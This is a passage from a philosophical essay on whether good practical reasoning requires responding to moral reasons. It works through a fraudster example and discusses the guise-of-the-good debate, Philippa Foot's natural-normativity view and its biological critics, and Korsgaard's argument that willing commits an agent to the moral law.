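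Velleman's man in despair is a better counterexample than Satan, because readers can imagine whatever they like about Satan. But the man may see the smashing as fitting, given how pointless everything seems to him, and Aquinas counted the fitting among the forms of good. The man would deny seeing it that way. Whether his denial settles the matter depends on how far people can be wrong about their own evaluations.

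The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from a "guise of reasons", the view that people want only to do what they believe they have reason to do. He notes that Velleman rejects the guise of the good but seems to accept something like this second view. Other critics concede less. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) argues that Satan and people who hate themselves simply love succeeding at what they do. Orsi reports in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* that Williams thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good.

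### Whether explaining is enough

Kieran Setiya objects to this view without relying on strange characters. He accepts Anscombe's point that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and can say why, but he thinks their answer only has to explain the action. The swindler may be forging the signature because it will get her into the account, even though this gives her no reason to forge it. Setiya asks why she could not believe both of these things about herself. If she can, she may act for a reason without seeing anything good in what she does.

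Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be compatible even though nobody could believe both about herself. In Moore's paradox, for example, it may be raining while Anna does not believe that it is, but Anna cannot sensibly think "It is raining and I don't believe it". Similarly, perhaps only an observer can say that the swindler is moved by something that gives her no reason to act. The reply shows that Setiya needs a further step, but not that the swindler couldn't have both beliefs.

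In *On the Guise of the Good*, Joseph Raz (2008) gives the example of Jill, who has killed Jim. She was jealous of him, she flew into a rage, and she wanted to inherit his money. These may all be true explanations of the killing, and Jill may know them all. But only the inheritance explains why she *decided* to kill him when she could have resisted her jealousy and rage, because only the inheritance seemed to her to count in favour of killing him. Raz thinks that Setiya's account cannot explain how the inheritance differs from the other two explanations.

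Setiya's supporters could say that the inheritance plays a different role because it guides Jill's choice of means, so she checks the will before buying the poison. Raz's better point is that Jill can weigh the inheritance against other things. If she learned that she would never sleep soundly again, she might hesitate. It is hard to see how she could weigh the money against her sleep without seeing some merit in each. This supports the aim claim for people who deliberate, including the swindler, who deliberates for two years.

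Setiya also argues that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, begins with a man called Dave, who knelt in front of an approaching car because it struck him as what he should do and seemed to make perfect sense. When the driver stopped and asked what he was doing, Dave said he didn't know. Boswell thinks Setiya's objection has force only because defenders of the view have said too little about what makes an action intelligible. Anscombe's treatment of the mud suggests the same. The man who wants it would not make his desire intelligible by saying "It's good", because his listeners want to know what is good about it.

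### How far Raz and Tenenbaum can defend it

Raz gives up the claim that the doctrine covers every intentional action. People run their fingers through their hair while thinking about something else. A woman acting on a hypnotist's suggestion puts on a dress and takes it off again, and a kleptomaniac walks out of a shop with a tin of gherkins. Raz says such people act intentionally only to a reduced degree, because they are barely paying attention to what they are doing or because something has interfered with their normal control. He therefore limits the doctrine to actions done for a purpose.

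One of his cases does not fit this explanation. Jamie goes to the window to stare at people horribly injured in an accident, although he could stay away, knows the sight will disgust him, and thinks he has no reason to look. Raz suggests that Jamie may be confused about what a reason is, since satisfying an urge might be one. This reply is the weakest part of the defence, because the claim becomes very hard to test if its defenders can say that people who seem to refute it are confused about what a reason is.

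Raz has a better answer for people who do something because it is bad. A later paper, *The Guise of the Bad* (Raz 2016), distinguishes being moved by the badness of an action from taking its badness as a reason to do it. People can be unaware of their motives. The person who makes the cutting remark may tell herself that her victim needed to hear it, when she is actually attracted by the hurt. She is moved by something bad, but she still acts on what she sees as a reason. The distinction helps less with someone who knows exactly what attracts her and offers no excuse.

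Tenenbaum defends the view by treating desires as appearances of the good rather than beliefs about it. In an example of Gary Watson's, a squash player who has just lost feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, though he doesn't believe that this would be good. Tenenbaum compares the urge to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Tenenbaum also thinks that something can appear good to a child or an animal that has no concept of goodness, much as a dog can believe there is food in its bowl without having a concept of truth.

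The doctrine risks becoming trivial. If every desire automatically counts as an appearance of the good, the claim that action aims at the good amounts to little more than the claim that people want what they want. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the claim is false, because people act for other things as well. Tenenbaum looks for a position in between. Belief in general aims at truth, which lets us criticise people who believe things on poor evidence, though it doesn't settle which beliefs are true. If action aims at the good in a similar way, we can criticise people who act on bad reasons. This is an advantage over views on which someone who acts for bad reasons fully achieves what action aims at. But the defence works only because it leaves open what is good.

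### From good to morally good

The view that every agent pursues something as good does not imply that agents aim at what is *morally* good. Raz uses "good" more broadly than ordinary English does, to cover whatever makes an action worth doing in some respect, such as its being enjoyable or helpful. Tenenbaum points out that amoralists and psychopaths are not counterexamples, since they may pursue things they see as good without caring whether those things are morally good. In one of Raz's examples, Jill kills her uncle for his fortune. She would probably deny that the killing had any value, because she takes "value" to mean moral value, but she still sees the inheritance as counting in its favour.

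The swindler sees her own comfort as good, but she need not see anything good in the pensioners' ruin. Raz describes a man, Ignatius, who puts a bomb on a passenger flight to destroy incriminating documents. He kills everyone on board, and kills them intentionally, but he would have been just as happy if the plane had been empty. The swindler likewise foresees the pensioners' ruin but has no use for it.

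Drawing on Anscombe and Aquinas, Candace Vogler argues in *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) that people can pursue something as good and still be rationally vicious. She classifies reasons for acting using Aquinas's idea that an action can attract someone as useful, pleasant or fitting. A wicked plan can offer all three kinds of good. A swindler may even keep her word to her partner partly because she thinks it the fitting way for one professional to treat another. Her steps also lead to her end as reliably as those in any honest plan. Vogler concludes that vicious people can reason without fault. Aquinas thought wrongdoing contrary to reason, but on her reading he could show this only with the help of his theology. Without it, she thinks, there is no systematic and uncontroversial way to show that wrongdoing must be irrational.

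Her conclusion depends on treating the relation of means to ends as central to practical reasoning. The aim claim cannot show whether that relation is central, since it requires only that the swindler see something good in her end.

The comparison with belief shows that the swindler has made a mistake only if we add two assumptions. Someone with a false belief has missed what belief aims at, even if she never finds out, so if action aims at the good and the fraud is bad, the swindler might have failed by her own standard. But she saw the fraud as a way to a comfortable life, and if it succeeds she will have the comfort she expected. To find a mistake, we have to assume that in going ahead she also concluded that the fraud was worth committing *all told*, and that the pensioners' ruin makes this conclusion false. Some versions of the doctrine include the first assumption, because they treat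 acting as reaching a verdict of that kind. The second is close to the reasons claim itself and needs its own argument.

If the aim claim is true, it limits what we can understand as action. If the swindler said that she saw nothing in the fraud for herself or anyone else, not money, amusement or even spite, people would start to wonder whether she was ill. Gibbard's Caligula, who wants others to suffer for its own sake, is closer to the limit of what we can understand. If he sees their suffering as good in itself, he fits the lenient version of the doctrine, but he seems not to fit Anscombe's version, because suffering is not really a form of good. He can meet even her condition, though, if he enjoys watching them suffer, since pleasure is a form of good.

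The claim that every agent pursues something as good has no moral content without a further premise. A swindler can admit that a comfortable old age is as good for the pensioners she cheats as it is for her, and still ask why their comfort should affect what she does. Foot, in her later work, looked for the missing premise in facts about human life. Korsgaard looks for it in what the swindler commits herself to by valuing her own ends.

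## The view that good human reasoning includes moral reasons

In her last works, Philippa Foot argued that the swindler reasons badly. In her view, the pensioners' ruin is a reason against the fraud, and human beings who reason well take account of such reasons. This is a version of the reasons claim, and it contradicts what she argued in 1972. Her argument for it begins with plants and animals.

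### How a fern can be defective

Foot built on Michael Thompson's work on the logic of sentences like "Humans have 32 teeth". This sentence is part of a description of how human beings are put together and how they live. As Foot told Voorhoeve, very few people actually have 32 teeth, so it cannot mean that all or even most humans do, but it means more than that some do. Thompson calls such sentences natural-historical judgements. The way of living they describe is a life form.

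Biologists also write like this. *Are life forms real?* (Lockhart and Lott, 2024) cites a statement in a book on monarch butterflies that all monarchs go through five larval stages. The same book reports studies in which over 90 per cent of monarchs died as eggs or larvae. The statement describes how a monarch develops when nothing interrupts it, and would be false as a statistical claim.

Thompson argues that nobody could recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. To see that a thing is alive, we have to see it as eating, growing, reproducing or doing something else that living things do. But the chemistry alone does not settle which of these it is doing. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but only maintains the body in a horse. We can tell the difference because we know something about how amoebas and horses live.

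A life form also gives us a standard for judging individuals. Suppose ferns of a certain kind uncurl their fronds in spring and use them to catch the light. If a fern of this kind on my windowsill keeps its fronds curled, something is wrong with it. That judgment follows from how such ferns live and a fact about this one, so someone who hates ferns can reach it as easily as a gardener. We have no such standard for how a rubbish heap grows, because it has no life form.

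Foot called this kind of evaluation natural normativity. She did not think every oddity is a defect. A peacock needs its coloured tail to attract a mate, but as far as she knew the blue tit's patch of blue does nothing for it, so a blue tit without one is merely unusual. A defect can also happen to help an animal. Foot told Baggini, in *The Natural*, that a deer that made itself as small as possible when a predator came, as a hedgehog does, would be a defective deer, even if by chance it was the one that survived.

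### From the fern to the will

Foot thought that moral judgements about people have the same structure. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf, even if it is well fed. The swindler seems to be in a similar position, since she benefits from trust that other people maintain.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued that human beings need promises because they constantly need others to do things for them and can get only a little of this by force or affection. If promises bind, a farmer can lend his neighbour seed in spring and count on a share of the harvest in autumn. Anscombe called this kind of need an "Aristotelian necessity", meaning that some good depends on the thing needed. Philippa Foot argued that human beings need to be able to rely on promises much as owls need to see in the dark, and that a person who breaks her word whenever it benefits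 her is therefore defective.

Foot treated other virtues in the same way. Human children are born helpless and have to learn to speak, so human beings need to look after them, whether or not a particular adult likes children. Animals that enjoyed alcohol would probably drink themselves to death. People can foresee what drink will do to them, so they can develop temperance, and they need to. Foot saw no point in this series at which we start judging in an entirely different way. We blame people for vices, which are defects of the will, but not for bad eyesight.

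Foot said explicitly that human good is not the same as plant or animal good, so her view is not that virtue helps people survive and have children. She thought that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that someone who chooses not to have children need not be choosing badly. People act on what they see as good, and they can be right to put something else ahead of staying alive.

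This shows at most that the swindler is a defective human being. Foot also needed an account of reasons, because so far the standard for a good human being might give nobody a reason to meet it, just as a perfect knife gives nobody a reason to use it.

### Quinn's question

Foot had spent much of her career looking for a theory of rationality that just actions would satisfy. She found an alternative to this approach in the work of Warren Quinn, who devised the example of the man who turns on radios. Quinn considered two theories of rationality. On one, a rational person does whatever will best satisfy her desires. On the other, she does whatever is best for her, with "best for her" understood in non-moral terms.

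Both theories can recommend disgraceful actions. Gibbard's Caligula, for example, wants other people to suffer. If he gets bored and lets a victim off lightly, then according to the desire theory he has made a mistake and should have been more thorough. Quinn asked what would be so important about practical rationality if it could require such things. We treat it as a kind of master virtue that settles what to do when other considerations conflict, and it is hard to see why it should have that role if it can require a cruel man to carry out his cruelty efficiently.

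Foot thought this brilliant, and she drew a more general conclusion from it. Quinn was arguing only against the two theories, but she reasoned that if one theory of rationality can fail because it approves of shameful actions, so can any other. As she told Voorhoeve, "rationality must pass the test of morality".

A follower of Hume can reply by giving up the idea that rationality is a master virtue. Perhaps being rational is more like being good with money, a useful skill that bad people can have. Voorhoeve suggested something like this to Foot when he said that consistency matters to people because it helps them get what they care about. She asked him why only a person's own desires should count, and whether he meant the person's present desires or those they will have in twenty years. Her challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that the modest view is false. Quinn's argument works against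 people who think both that reason has final authority over what to do and that it only serves desire or self-interest. They have to give up one of these beliefs, but the argument doesn't show which.

### Two cases

Foot also tried to show that we already let our judgements about conduct correct our theories of rationality. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she considers someone who puts her future at risk for a trivial, passing desire. A medical student, for example, might miss her final examination because she wants to finish a jigsaw. If she wants this more than anything else at that moment, a theory that bases reasons on present desires gives us no grounds to criticise her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Foot thinks we keep the judgement that such a person is foolish and adjust the theory to fit.

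Foot wanted to treat injustice in the same way. She thought human beings need prudence, justice, and efficient means to their ends, and this gives her a single explanation of why a failure in any of the three is a defect in practical rationality. On her view, the swindler is prudent and takes efficient means to his ends, but lacks justice.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because far fewer people would call a successful swindler foolish, as opposed to wicked. Nearly everyone would call the student foolish, and she will probably agree by the following week. Her case shows that a firm judgement can overturn a theory of rationality, but people disagree about whether the swindler's injustice is also a failure of rationality.

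In the other case, which is real, a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents on 3 February 1944 that he and a friend, Gustave G., had been condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. He said they would rather die than stain their consciences with "such deeds of horror". In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), her last published essay, Foot asks whether his choice was rational and which theory could explain why.

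Foot thinks that self-interest cannot explain why it was rational for a man to die rather than do something terrible. People who do terrible things may suffer remorse or lose the ability to enjoy innocent pleasures, but this man's alternative was death, and Foot finds something dishonest in assuming that virtue must always serve a person's interests best. She also rejects the explanation that he was doing what he most wanted. She says that anyone who offers it is either calling his choice rational simply because he made it or pretending that he had stopped wanting to live.

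Foot dismisses the second explanation too quickly. Hume's followers can say that the boy who wrote the letter badly wanted to live but wanted even more to keep out of the SS's crimes, so his choice was rational given what he cared about. They have more difficulty with a second boy, who knows just as well what the SS does but doesn't mind. They have to say that its crimes give him no reason to refuse, while Foot can say that he has the same reason as the first boy. Anyone who finds it obvious that the second boy has a reason to refuse has some grounds for preferring her view.

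She concludes that if a theory makes the farm boy's refusal look doubtfully rational, that counts against the theory. She no longer thinks anyone has to show that his refusal benefited him or served his strongest desire.

### When moral reasons lose

Foot thought the popular phrase "moral considerations are overriding" rests on a confusion. A moral consideration is a fact, such as that someone has made a promise or that an action will hurt somebody. Such facts give people reasons, but other reasons can outweigh them. A soldier in enemy hands, for example, may lie to save himself. Someone who has made a trivial promise may break it if she unexpectedly gets the chance to do something she has longed to do for years. Foot counted self-interest, desire, family and friendship as sources of reasons in their own right.

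Foot did think that an action that is shameful all things considered is contrary to practical rationality. That judgment already takes every reason into account, so no further reason can outweigh it. The swindler's wish for a comfortable old age gives her a real reason to commit the fraud. Her mistake, according to Foot, is to give no weight to forty people's savings, and her comfort could not justify taking them on any sensible weighing.

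### Whether biology supplies these norms

The best-known biological objection comes from William FitzPatrick, who restates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. The noise can be useful, for instance to a doctor with a stethoscope, but only pumping is the heart's function. FitzPatrick thinks only natural selection can explain the difference. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product of the pumping.

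If a part gets its function from natural selection, functions do not exist for the good of the organism, because selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes behind them. These traits often help the animal too, but a trait that makes its bearers miserable can still have a function. The standards we find in nature would then have little to do with flourishing, and it is hard to see why anyone should base ethics on them. Millum (2006) likewise prefers to explain functions by adaptation, and thinks it unlikely that human beings are adapted to be as virtuous as possible. Jay Odenbaugh, whose argument Lockhart and Lott describe, adds that xenophobia and sexual violence might turn out to have functions in human life.

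Foot's defenders reply that FitzPatrick confuses the question of what a part does in an organism's life with the question of how organisms came to have that part. Lockhart and Lott point out that William Harvey was answering the first question when he said that the heart pumps blood, and that he would have been right whether God or natural selection had produced hearts. Lott (2012) had already answered FitzPatrick directly in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, arguing that Foot's notion of function can be used to distinguish real functions from lucky benefits.

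Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, draws instead on a rival theory in the philosophy of biology, the organisational account. Roughly, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the organism that in turn maintains the part. The heart's pumping helps sustain the body, which sustains the heart, but the noise it makes does not. This account distinguishes the heart's function from a side effect without relying on evolutionary history, and it connects function with the organism's own good.

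A bolder reply is that biologists cannot do without life forms. In another paper, Moosavi attributes this argument to John Hacker-Wright and Lott. Lockhart and Lott illustrate it with an article on the membranes of pigs' red blood cells. If a disease deformed these membranes in 99 per cent of domestic pigs, the researchers would have no reason to withdraw their findings, because they described how the membrane works, not how common normal membranes are.

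Tim Lewens raises a different problem in *Species natures* (2020). If neither statistics nor evolutionary history makes a natural-historical judgement true, it is unclear what does. For example, one person might say that the human being lives to 60, and another that it lives to 110 and nearly everyone dies too soon. Lewens accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we have to think about organisms in terms of life forms, but he suggests that we may project these forms onto nature.

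Lockhart and Lott answer that both statements about lifespan are false, because life forms often allow a range. Sea otters, for example, have between 600,000 and a million hair follicles per square inch. An otter with 900,000 is sound, while one with 100,000 would be defective and would probably freeze. They say we learn such things by watching the animals. We don't need a statistical survey or a theory of zebra evolution to find out that zebras' kidneys balance the fluid in their bodies and do not store sperm.

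These replies seem fairly strong for plants and animals, but they are much weaker for human beings. Lockhart and Lott deliberately set aside the human case, and Moosavi accepts that we cannot learn in detail from biology what human flourishing involves. So biology may be compatible with the norms Foot describes, but it does not supply them. This would not have disappointed Foot, who never thought a biologist could discover whether the farm boy chose well.

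### Whether vice could be natural

Critics have also argued that vice might be part of the human way of life. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, attributes to Alasdair MacIntyre the point that a species can contain different types, and that promise-breakers might be one enduring type of human. Chrisoula Andreou has made a similar argument. A mostly honest town can support a few swindlers indefinitely, so swindlers may be no more defective than left-handed people.

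Foot's supporters reply that natural-historical judgements are not about what is common or what lasts, since diseases last too. This is right, but it does not fully answer the objection. Lockhart and Lott themselves allow that a life form can include alternatives, so that members of a species may grow in one of two ways. A critic can then ask why the description of human life should not include keeping one's word and living off those who do as two such alternatives.

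Moosavi's own revision of the view makes the question more pressing. In *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, she argues that the standard version misjudges individuals whose unusual adjustments work for them. Suppose a dog loses a leg and develops a hopping gait that no other dog uses. It seems wrong to count the gait as a defect just because dogs do not normally hop. But a swindler might say that fraud is an adjustment that works for her, so a theory that does not count the dog's gait as a defect needs some way to explain why her fraud is one.

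The natural answer is that swindling does human beings no good. It harms the victims, and Foot would add that the swindler herself does not really benefit. She defended this last claim with the example of Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children and enjoyed it. She thought we surely would not say that someone who made it possible for them to go on had benefited them. She inferred that when we call happiness the human good, we mean the enjoyment of good things and exclude pleasure in evil.

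This protects the theory from the Wests, but it puts a moral judgement into the idea of human good. *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel* (2006), an earlier paper by Woodcock, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If we describe human life without relying on moral views, some objectionable conduct may count as good. If we rely on moral views to exclude such conduct, we have assumed what the description was supposed to establish.

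Jordan accepts that we cannot read Foot's standard off from how people typically live. He denies that this is a weakness, because on his reading she never meant to justify a conception of human goodness from outside. Hähnel (2024), in *Aristotelian Naturalism and the Imperfect Project of Normalizing Ethics*, similarly treats the approach as a theory of what is ethically self-evident, one that leaves things as they are.

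Thompson's account of life is circular in a comparable way. He thinks we cannot define "organism", "eating" or "reproduction" without using other concepts of the same family, and biologists use these concepts without difficulty. But biologists can test their descriptions of zebras, for example, by observing more zebras. Moral descriptions of human life have some independent support of this sort. Anyone can see that infants die without care, that old people become ill and need help, and that loneliness is bad for most people. Foot remarked that places without justice and charity, such as Russia under the Stalinists or Sicily under the Mafia, tend to be wretched places to live.

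These facts make a good case that people need justice and charity around them, but a weaker case that each person needs to *be* just. The swindler can accept all of them and hope that everyone else stays honest. To count her as defective anyway, we have to judge her by her part in a shared way of life, as we judge the wolf that does not hunt, rather than by how much she benefits from it. That seems a reasonable way to judge a human being, but it is already close to a moral judgment. Eckert (2025) also warns that people disagree so deeply about what counts as natural that appeals to human nature leave much unsettled.

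Foot's account therefore avoids damaging circularity only if its aim is modest. It can explain to someone who already thinks there are moral reasons how those reasons fit with prudence and the rest of human life, but it cannot prove that there are any to someone who starts without moral assumptions.

### Whether the sceptic has to care about being a good human being

The swindler might accept that she is a defective human being and care no more than if she had learned that she was a poor dancer. Anselm Müller raises this problem in *Why Should I?* (2018). "Human beings who cheat are defective" is a theoretical statement, of the same kind as a statement about ferns, whereas "I ought not to cheat" is a practical judgement, which is supposed to lead her to act. Müller asks how she could intelligibly move from the first to the second, and he argues that *Natural Goodness* does not give a satisfactory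 answer.

In *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt suggest that this kind of objection often mistakenly assumes that Foot derives all other obligations from an obligation to be a good human being. They argue that her theory contains no such obligation. If they are right, the swindler's reason to stop is that forty people will lose their savings, whether or not she cares about being a good human being. Likewise, smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire even for someone who does not care about being a good thinker. The facts about human life explain why people who reason well respond to smoke and to suffering, but these facts are not an extra premise in their reasoning.

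This seems the best reply available to Foot. She could also say that the swindler's demand for a further reason makes no sense. If taking account of the pensioners is part of practical rationality, then asking why the swindler should do it is asking why she should do what is rational. Foot thought that reasons have to come to an end there. The swindler can reasonably object that this assumes what she disputes, which is that practical rationality includes taking account of the pensioners. The reply shows that Foot's view is coherent and that the swindler's indifference doesn't refute it, but it gives the swindler no new argument for accepting it.

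Woodcock considers a stranger challenge, from Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981). Dolarhyde thinks that he is no longer a man and is turning into a higher kind of being, so he denies that human standards apply to him rather than asking why he should live up to them. Woodcock thinks that Foot's defenders are badly placed to answer, because they have protected their descriptions of life forms from awkward biological facts by saying that we partly bring these descriptions to nature ourselves. He asks why, in that case, Dolarhyde cannot bring his own.

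The objection is less troubling than it looks. We may need the general concept of a life form to observe living things at all, but we find out which life form a creature has by observing it. Dolarhyde was born to human parents and gets hungry, tired and ill in human ways. His belief that he is a dragon doesn't change what he is, just as a man who believes he is made of glass still needs to eat.

### A thesis about human reasoners

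On Foot's view, what counts as reasoning well depends on the kind of creature doing the reasoning, so creatures with a different life form could have different norms. Anscombe's explanation of why promises bind would not apply to intelligent aliens who hatched fully grown, lived alone, and never needed one another's help. Such an alien might break its word and still be reasoning well by the standards of its kind. Woodcock suggests that the norms for aliens who lived more as we do would probably overlap with ours.

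Foot's defenders could avoid this result by saying that justice binds every rational being, whatever its way of life. But as Woodcock notes, they would then hold a version of Kant's ethics, and the discussion of ferns and wolves would be unnecessary. Foot holds that human practical rationality includes responding to moral reasons. This does not imply that practical rationality as such does, and it leaves open whether this is true of other kinds of rational beings.

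## The view that willing anything commits an agent to the moral law

Foot's argument depends on how human beings live, while Christine Korsgaard's starts from what the swindler does whenever she makes up her mind. If Korsgaard is right, the swindler has already accepted the moral law, which forbids her plan, just by forming the plan and keeping to it. This commitment claim would hold for any agent able to ask whether an impulse is a reason to act.

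Korsgaard has made three main arguments for this view, in 1996, 1997 and 2009, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

### From reflection to the value of humanity

The best-known version comes from *The Sources of Normativity*, which Korsgaard gave as lectures in 1992 and published as a book in 1996. She thinks that an animal that wants food simply goes for it, but a person can notice the desire and then has to decide whether to act on it.

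1. A reflective agent cannot act on a desire merely because she has it. She has to endorse it, which means treating it as a reason.
2. To decide which desires to endorse she needs a principle, and it has to be one she regards as her own. Otherwise something outside her would be making the choice.
3. She finds such principles in her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
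4. She needs some practical identity because she is human, and human beings are reflective animals who cannot act without reasons.
5. Her identities can give her reasons only if it matters whether beings like her live up to them. So whenever she acts, she treats her own humanity as valuable.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to reflect and to value things. A practical identity can be almost anything. Someone may be a psychiatrist, a Catholic and a friend at the same time, and each identity rules out some actions. A psychiatrist, for example, doesn't repeat what her patients tell her. A person who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" is also expressing a practical identity.

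To show how reflection leads from particular identities to humanity, Korsgaard uses the example of a communitarian, who thinks that people need close ties to a particular community. On reflection, he sees that his loyalty to his own village matters partly because human beings need such loyalties. He has that reason as a human being rather than as a villager, and he has begun to treat being human as an identity that matters.

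According to Pendlebury (2025), some recent critics object that picturing a person as standing back from her desires makes those desires look like alien impulses that have nothing to do with her reason, though many of these critics doubt that Korsgaard means this. Korsgaard does say that inclinations automatically come up for consideration as possible reasons. The swindler can ask whether a house by the sea is worth two years' work without feeling that the desire came from someone else.

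The step to the value of humanity is weaker. Korsgaard credits Kant with arguing that things are important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. But something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself, as a fever makes medicine worth having. Korsgaard's own version is better, because it asks what a person could say to herself once she understood why she needs an identity. If this person said that it doesn't matter at all what human beings do, she would have no reason to do anything. The swindler could hardly say this and go back to her accounts, but she can say that it matters to her what *she* does. She would then be valuing her own humanity, but nothing would yet follow about the value of the pensioners' humanity.

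### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard's lectures, imagined an ideal Mafioso who lives by "a code of strength and honour". Pauer-Studer (2017) describes the exchange in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*. The Mafioso holds himself to the code rather than doing whatever he feels like. If it requires him to shoot a friend who has talked to the police, he may have to overcome pity and fear to do it, and he would despise himself if he failed. He reflects and endorses a principle that expresses who he thinks he is. On Korsgaard's account of where obligations come from, he therefore seems to have an obligation to shoot.

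Korsgaard accepts this. She says that the Mafioso's obligations are real, but that the value of his humanity underlies his role, and that if he reflected far enough he would see this and give up the code. Whether he gets that far "depends on how much of the light of reflection is on".

Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of morality cannot depend on a Mafioso's ability to reflect. Korsgaard can fairly reply that the Mafioso can be committed to the moral law without having noticed it.

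That does not answer Cohen, because it is unclear why more reflection should lead the Mafioso to value his victims. He might reflect further and conclude that men need a code to live by and that his is a good one. Korsgaard's concession is also awkward. In *The Sources of Normativity* she says that accepting the laws of morality does not cancel the other laws a person lives by, and that morality need not always win when they conflict. So on her view, until the Mafioso gives up the code, he has a real obligation to shoot his friend and another not to. Most people would say that he only thinks he has an obligation to shoot.

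### Why wanting an end is not enough

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that it is unstable to accept the instrumental principle while rejecting every other requirement of practical reason.

1. A principle can guide people only if they can violate it.
2. If a person's end is simply whatever she most wants at the moment, she cannot violate the instrumental principle. When she balks at the means, she must want something else more, so her end has changed.
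3. Her end must therefore be something she can hold herself to even when her desires pull the other way, and for that she has to think that she has reason to pursue it.
4. So nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless reason also requires something of the ends.

Suppose the swindler reaches the bank counter with her forged signature, loses her nerve and walks out. Hume's more moderate followers want to say that she has been irrational, since she still means to commit the fraud and has abandoned the only way to do it. But if her ends are just her strongest desires, her end at that moment was to leave the bank, and walking out was an effective means to that end.

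This is a good argument against identifying ends with strongest desires, but a weaker one against identifying them with plans. The swindler settled on the fraud two years ago, and she can still have that plan when her nerve fails, so she can act against it. The instrumental principle then requires her to hand over the signature or drop the plan. We can apply the principle without deciding whether the plan was worth having.

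Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about instrumental reason. It seems odd that merely wanting something should require a person to take the means to it, so one is tempted to think that the requirement applies only to ends that have more to recommend them. Wallace finds this hard to reconcile with our tendency to apply the requirement even to ends the agent considers worthless. If a man decides on a petty revenge that he himself sees no value in, and then forgets to find out where his enemy lives, he has still failed in his instrumental reasoning.

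Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* is more radical. He sets two conditions, reasonable expectation and possible violation, for a norm requiring people to take the means to their ends. He finds that no interpretation of the norm meets both, including Korsgaard's, and suggests that there is no such norm of reason. Instead, each desire for an end would bring its own requirement to pursue the means. If he is right, Korsgaard's argument has no agreed principle to start from.

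Even if her argument succeeds, it does little to establish a commitment to morality. It requires the swindler to see her end as something she has reason to pursue, and she does see a comfortable old age that way. She might even think that reason requires everyone to provide for their old age. That requirement would satisfy the argument even if it were prudential rather than moral.

### Acting as a whole

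In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that for a movement to be somebody's action, it has to come from the person as a whole and not merely from something in them, such as a craving or a reflex.

1. If an action is mine, I am its cause, and an impulse of mine is not the same thing as me.
2. So when I deliberate, I must regard myself as something over and above my impulses, which chooses among them.
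3. Suppose I treat an impulse as a reason on this occasion only, with no implications for any other occasion, however similar. Then nothing distinguishes my choosing to follow the impulse from the impulse simply winning.
4. So to act at all, I must act on a principle that also covers other cases.
5. To do that is to will my maxim (the principle of doing a certain thing for a certain end) as a universal law, and this is what the categorical imperative tells me to do.

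Korsgaard calls willing for a reason that applies on one occasion only "particularistic willing", and she thinks it is impossible. A man in a café might take a second slice of cake because he wants it, but deny that wanting cake was a reason to take any yesterday or will be one in five minutes. A moment later he might leave because he wants to, and again deny that wanting to leave is a reason at any other time. One impulse has moved him and then another, and he seems to have no view of his own about cake or about leaving.

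An agent can act on a universal principle and still respond to circumstances. A woman who has decided to see the dentist on Tuesday can stay at home if the clinic burns down, because her principle allowed for changing her mind for good reasons, including ones she hadn't thought of.

Universality is the most secure part of Korsgaard's case, partly because it requires so little. It holds even if, as some philosophers think, a sensible person can respond to a situation without applying any principle. A woman who gives her coat to a shivering stranger may be unable to say when she would do it again, but she would still find it strange to say that the cold was a reason on Monday and not on Tuesday, in a case exactly alike. If that is all universality amounts to, nearly everyone who acts for a reason achieves it, including the swindler, who refuses small sums today for a reason that she applied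 last month and will apply again next month.

Korsgaard compares agency with building a house. A house has to give shelter, and someone who doesn't care whether it does is not really building one. She thinks people likewise cannot reject the standards of agency while they go on acting, though David Enoch doubts that this gives anyone a reason to be an agent.

### The gap between a law and the moral law

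Korsgaard says that this does not yet establish morality. Kant treated the categorical imperative as the moral law, but Korsgaard separates them. She uses "categorical imperative" to mean the requirement to act only on maxims one can will as laws. The moral law is more demanding because it allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as common rules for "a workable cooperative system".

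The categorical imperative leaves open how much the law has to cover. A person who treats each desire as a reason when it arises has a law of a sort, and Korsgaard says she behaves like a wanton. A person whose law covers the interests of her whole life is an egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. The swindler, who gives up money today for the sake of her old age, is an egoist who follows her law unusually consistently.

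Kant's test of universal law assumes that the egoist's law has to be a law for everyone. Under the test, she cannot will that everyone forge signatures whenever it pays, because banks would then stop trusting signatures and forgery would no longer work. But she can reply that her law governs only her own life. She can also say that it holds for everyone, in the sense that each person has reason to look after himself, and still hope that other people will not act on their reasons. Similarly, a chess player can believe that her opponent has every reason to take her queen and hope that he doesn't see how.

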